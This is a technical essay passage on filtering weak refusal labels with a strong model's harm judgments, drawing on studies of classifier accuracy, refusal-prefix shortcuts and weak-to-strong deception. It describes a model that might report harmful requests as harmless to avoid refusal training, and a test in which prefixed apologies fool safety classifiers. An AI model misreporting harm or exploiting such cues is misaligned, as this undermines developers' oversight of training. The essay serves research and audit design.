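Harm can also depend on who is asking. "Which beer goes best with pizza?" is an ordinary question from an adult, but a homework helper for ten-year-olds should decline it. If the weak labeler learned from that service's data and the strong model sees only the question, the strong model will overrule a correct refusal. Here too, the developer can give the strong model the missing context by describing the service and its users.

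The strong model is harder to help with requests whose wording hides their purpose. Someone may ask for a friendly message to a colleague that brings up the name of her first pet, a common security question. The request may be innocent or part of an attempt to get into her account, and the text alone doesn't show which. Latent Guard's misses on persuasive requests showed that rewording can cause errors in a model's internal signals as well as in its answers.

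Finally, a small classifier may be more accurate than a general model in a narrow field. Suppose a ticket marketplace has trained one on thousands of listings that broke its resale rules. A user asks for help with a listing that offers a concert programme for £200 "with a free ticket". The classifier's training data included many examples of this trick, but a general model may treat the listing as the sale of an expensive programme.

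### Specialised classifiers and general models by category

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared safety classifiers with general models on 11 categories of harm, using about 30 openly harmful prompts in each. They asked the general models only whether each prompt was harmful or benign. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts detected in seven of the categories. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter moderation model, and Lakera is a commercial product.

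| Category | Llama Guard 4 | Lakera | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 70 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 57 | 50 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Malware and hacking | 80 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Privacy | 43 | 53 | 100 | 80 | 67 |
| Disinformation | 47 | 47 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Government decisions | 57 | 80 | 73 | 67 | 67 |
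| Expert advice | 47 | 43 | 30 | 20 | 3 |

The general models did better in most categories, and all six that Mariaccia and colleagues tested detected every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They also raised fewer false alarms in some cases. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of benign prompts, compared with 10.1% for Lakera, so GPT-4 might remove many of Lakera's false refusals.

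The exception is expert advice, where Llama Guard 4 detected 14 of the 30 prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 6. Filtering Llama Guard's refusals with Claude's judgments would therefore discard at least 8 of the 14 correct catches, and more if Llama Guard missed any of the 6 prompts Claude detected. DeepSeek V3 detected one prompt, so filtering with its judgments would discard at least 13. For expert advice, *b* would be at least 0.57 with Claude and 0.93 with DeepSeek, while for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts it would be zero with either.

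The expert advice category probably consists largely of harms defined by policy. Its name matches company rules on medical, legal or financial advice, and the researchers drew their categories partly from OpenAI's usage policies. This is a guess, because they keep most of the prompts private. The samples are small enough that Llama Guard's lead over GPT-4 in this category, 14 detections against 9, could easily be chance, though its lead over DeepSeek probably isn't. GPT-4 has an advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labeling.

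These tests date from early 2025, and newer models may recognise more of the prompts. But greater ability alone doesn't enable a model to identify which advice a company has decided not to give. Size also matters to the comparison, since these general models are much larger than the ones Hu tested. Most of those did worse than the specialised classifier WildGuard.

More recent models still treat categories unevenly, at least in their behaviour. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine models on harmless tasks involving harmful text from the user. Its risk score averaged 4.81 for graphic violence and 0.88 for hate, although OpenAI's usage policy restricts both. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored above 5 on graphic violence. These scores don't measure harm judgments, since a model may go along with a task while recognising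 the text as harmful, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume the same *b* in every category.

### Small classifiers use shortcuts too

A small classifier can get the right answer by relying on a cue that usually accompanies that answer, and then it fails when the cue is missing or misleading. So its label shouldn't settle every disagreement, even in its own field.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found such a cue in classifiers that judge a chatbot's replies. In WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". The label is reasonable for each reply, but a classifier trained on them can learn that an apology makes a reply safe.

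To test this, they added a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of 282 harmful replies, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such refusals changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they added three sentences that weren't refusals, including one about the capital of France.

| Classifier | Harmful replies detected at first (%) | Verdict changed by a refusal (%) | Verdict changed by a control (%) |
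|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

All these percentages are shares of the 282 replies. Only a reply that the classifier had detected as harmful could change to "unharmful", so refusals reversed more than half of WildGuard's correct detections. More complete refusals had a greater effect. "I cannot" changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, the full sentence changed 21.4%, and the full sentence with an apology changed 37.7%. The words "fulfill your request" on their own changed none.

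Nemotron Safety Guard was barely affected. Its training data include 5,200 extra safe replies that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the harm or offering other help. This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, although the classifiers also differ in other ways.

In the three families where Feng and colleagues tested two sizes, the smaller model was generally more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, which is some reason to trust a larger model more. However, the study concerns harmful replies that classifiers miss, not harmless requests that they refuse. It shows that a small classifier's verdict can depend on a phrase, but not how many of its refusals are mistaken. Using a probe to read the strong model's harm judgments has the same weakness, since *False Sense of Security* found that harmfulness probes learn surface patterns. When a small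 classifier and a strong model disagree about a request, the developer knows to check that request but doesn't know which model is right.

### When a model selects its own training labels

A filter removes correct catches where the strong model fails to recognise harm, so it tends to preserve the strong model's blind spots.

Suppose the weak labeler correctly refuses 60 requests for medicine recommendations, and the strong model classifies 50 of them as harmless. If the filter discards those 50 labels, the student trains on only 10 of the refusals. If the filter changes them to "comply", the student trains on 10 refusals and 50 "comply" labels, and learns the strong model's mistake. A developer who uses this student to judge the next batch of weak labels will probably lose more correct refusals of the same kind.

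Evaluating with the strong model can hide the damage. If the developer uses it to decide which discarded requests were harmful, the measured *b* will be zero regardless of the true value, because the filter discards only requests that the strong model labels harmless. If the developer also uses it to grade the trained student, it would count harmful answers in the affected category as acceptable.

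A filter based on harm judgments keeps one valuable set of labels, those on requests the strong model recognises as harmful but would answer anyway. This set may be large, since Mariaccia and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

### What experiments on deception have tested

More worryingly, a model might recognise a request as harmful but report it as harmless to avoid being trained to refuse. No published experiment appears to have found this in a label filter. The closest research, on *weak-to-strong deception*, studies whether students misbehave where their weak supervisors can't notice.

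Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless replies. They then repeated the training with a second, conflicting goal. One version rewarded the stronger model for harmful predictions. A more realistic version also trained it on 4,000 examples that favoured helpful replies.

The second goal caused new errors on items that the student had otherwise got right. The researchers measured how many of these fell where the strong model knew the answer and the weak one didn't:

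deception score = new errors on items that only the strong model knows / all new errors

A model counted as knowing an answer if a copy of it trained on correct labels gave that answer a probability of at least 0.75. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on items that only the strong model knows, the score is 30/100, or 0.3.

In tests where the models predicted which reply was more harmless, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between the models widened. Chance explains part of the rise, because a stronger student can answer more items that its supervisor can't, so more errors fall on those items. But with GPT-2 XL as the weak model, the score grew faster than the share of such items. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

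A simpler explanation is that a competing goal can change the student's prediction more easily on items where the weak model is unsure or wrong, because the weak labels there give the student little help towards the right answer. A student with no intention to deceive could therefore get a high score. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their results without a conflicting goal, since wrong weak labels are also more common on these items.

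One of their remedies, which resembles a filter, was to train students only on weak labels that were both correct and confident. A developer without true labels couldn't do this, and it did not lower the deception score. The score fell somewhat when the weak model taught a medium-sized model, which then taught the strong one.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, used a different measure, the share of a strong model's errors where it was confidently wrong and the weak model was close to undecided. With a margin of 0.2, for example, the strong model gives the right answer a probability below 0.3 and the weak model gives it a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Across four training procedures and two preference datasets, this share was most strongly associated with the variance of the strong model's scores. They propose this variance as an early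 warning, but an association can't show that a model's answers misrepresent what it has learned.

To remove supervision it dislikes, a model would have to prefer some training outcomes to others, work out that its harm judgments decide which labels survive, and misreport harm rarely enough to avoid notice. Neither study tested any of this. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mentions weak-to-strong deception as a reason its classifier, which decides when to use weak labels, may not be fully robust.

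A filter would give a deceptive model an unusually direct way to influence its training, because each false report of "harmless" removes a refusal label. A person who checks the discarded refusals can recognise a correct catch whether the strong model lied or made an honest mistake.

### Checking the discarded refusals

The sharp filter discards 1,140 refusals, of which 180 (15.8%) are correct catches. If the developer checks a random sample of 200 discards by hand, about 32 will be correct catches. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21% for their share of all discards, or 120 to 240 lost catches.

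This sample is enough to estimate the break-even ratio, which compares the false refusals and correct catches that the filter discards. Here the filter removes between about 4 and 8 false refusals for each correct catch. But *b* also depends on how many correct catches the filter kept, which in the running example is 1,620 of the 1,860 kept refusals. If only 180 of the kept refusals were correct, *b* would be 0.5 instead of 0.1, but a sample of the discards would look the same. The developer therefore has to sample the kept refusals too. In a sample of 200, about 174 would be correct, which gives an estimate of 1,620 in total. The two samples together put *b* between about 0.07 and 0.13. They also give an estimate of *a*, because the filter failed to remove the false refusals in the second sample.

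A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate can still be too small to estimate the rate for one category. Suppose 60 of the 1,140 discards are requests for expert advice. A random sample of 200 would include only about 10 of them. Even if none of those 10 were correct catches, the true share in that category could be as high as a quarter.

The developer can check more requests in the categories that cause concern and weight the results afterwards. For example, suppose reviewers check all 60 expert-advice discards and 140 of the other 1,080. If they find 30 correct catches in the first group and 19 in the second, the estimated total is

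30 + 19 × (1,080 / 140) = 177

An unrelated model can help find more of the losses. It scores every discard for harmfulness, and reviewers check the highest-scoring requests first. This recovers more correct catches for the same amount of work, but the checked requests are no longer a random sample, so the developer shouldn't use them to estimate *b* without correcting for how they were chosen.

The reviewers need the refusal policy and a description of the service, for the same reason the strong model does. They should not see either model's verdict, because it might influence their own.

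### A check of refusal labels by people

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) ran a human check with a similar design in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, a study of how often models refuse survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. A small language model decided whether each reply was a refusal. The researchers suspected that it counted some hedged answers as refusals, such as a reply that claims to have no data but then gives an estimate.

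Three people reviewed 500 replies that the model had labeled as refusals. A separate set of rules had flagged 138 as probably mislabeled, and the reviewers confirmed 123 of these. They disputed none of the 345 that the rules had marked as clear refusals. They found real answers in 13 of the remaining 17, which were in neither group. Zahraei and colleagues could estimate how many errors the rules had missed because the review included unflagged labels.

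They then applied the rules to all 218,901 replies that the model had called refusals. The rules flagged 36.5% of them, compared with 27.6% of the 500 reviewed replies. That difference is too large to be chance in a simple random sample, so the 500 may not have represented the full set. The errors also clustered by model. After correction, FANAR-1.9B's extra refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 to 1.9 percentage points, while the rates for most other models changed little. An audit of a refusal filter could miss a similar cluster if its sample left out the affected category.

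The reviewers agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.976), but they only had to decide whether a text contained an answer. People auditing a harm filter would have to decide whether refusing was right. Judgments about harm leave more room for disagreement, as the recheck of toxicity labels by Zhu and colleagues showed, so an audit should report how often its reviewers disagree.

### An experiment that would settle the question

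An audit shows what the filter did to the labels, but finding out what the student learns from them requires training it. A decisive experiment would train five copies of the same student, varying only the refuse-or-comply labels. The table uses the numbers from the running example.

| Training labels | False refusals | Correct refusals | What the student is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weak labels | 1,200 | 1,800 | Shows how much over-refusal the student inherits |
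| Weak labels after 1,140 random refusals are discarded | 744 | 1,116 | Shows the effect of simply training on fewer refusals |
| Weak labels filtered by the strong model | 240 | 1,620 | Tests the proposal |
| Weak labels filtered by an unrelated model | To be measured | To be measured | Tests whether any second opinion would do |
| True labels | 0 | 2,000 | Shows how much correcting labels could achieve |

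If the strong model's filter does no better than discarding refusals at random, its judgments have contributed nothing. The developer should adjust the unrelated model's threshold so that it also discards 1,140 refusals. If the unrelated model's filter does as well as the strong model's, the gain comes from having a second judge, and the developer can avoid letting a model select its own labels.

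True labels also correct the weak labeler's 200 misses, so a sixth student, trained after discarding only the 1,200 false refusals, would give a fairer upper limit for the filter. Each student would need several runs with different random seeds, so that chance differences between runs aren't mistaken for effects of the labels.

The developer would then measure how often each student refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones in each category. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has a useful format for this. It reports safety and helpfulness for four categories of harm, and separates malicious requests from dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. More than half of its prompts are in the "illicit" category, so an overall average would mostly reflect that category.

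The test needs about 200 harmful requests per category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a student that answers 10% of them and one that answers 20%, treating the two sets of results as independent. The 30 prompts per category that Mariaccia and colleagues used would be far too few. Testing both students on the same requests and comparing their responses request by request should reduce the number needed somewhat.

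Public datasets may not provide enough suitable requests. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that very few contain natural conversations between users and models, and that 113 are only in English. More than half of the datasets published in 2024 took at least some of their prompts from older ones, so a developer who trains on one dataset and tests on another may be testing on requests used in training. Requests from the developer's own service, labeled by people who know its policy, would be a better source.

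People should also check some of the students' replies. A student that has learned stock apologies may apologise and then give the harmful answer, and the refusal-cue study suggests that an automatic classifier could count such a reply as safe. This would inflate the safety scores of the students trained on the most refusals, making a filter look more dangerous than it is.

The proposal passes the test if the strong model's filter leads to fewer false refusals than random discards, without increasing harmful answers in any category. It may well pass in some categories and fail in others, such as expert advice. The developer could then apply the filter only where it passed, and elsewhere keep the weak labeler's refusals or pay people to review them.
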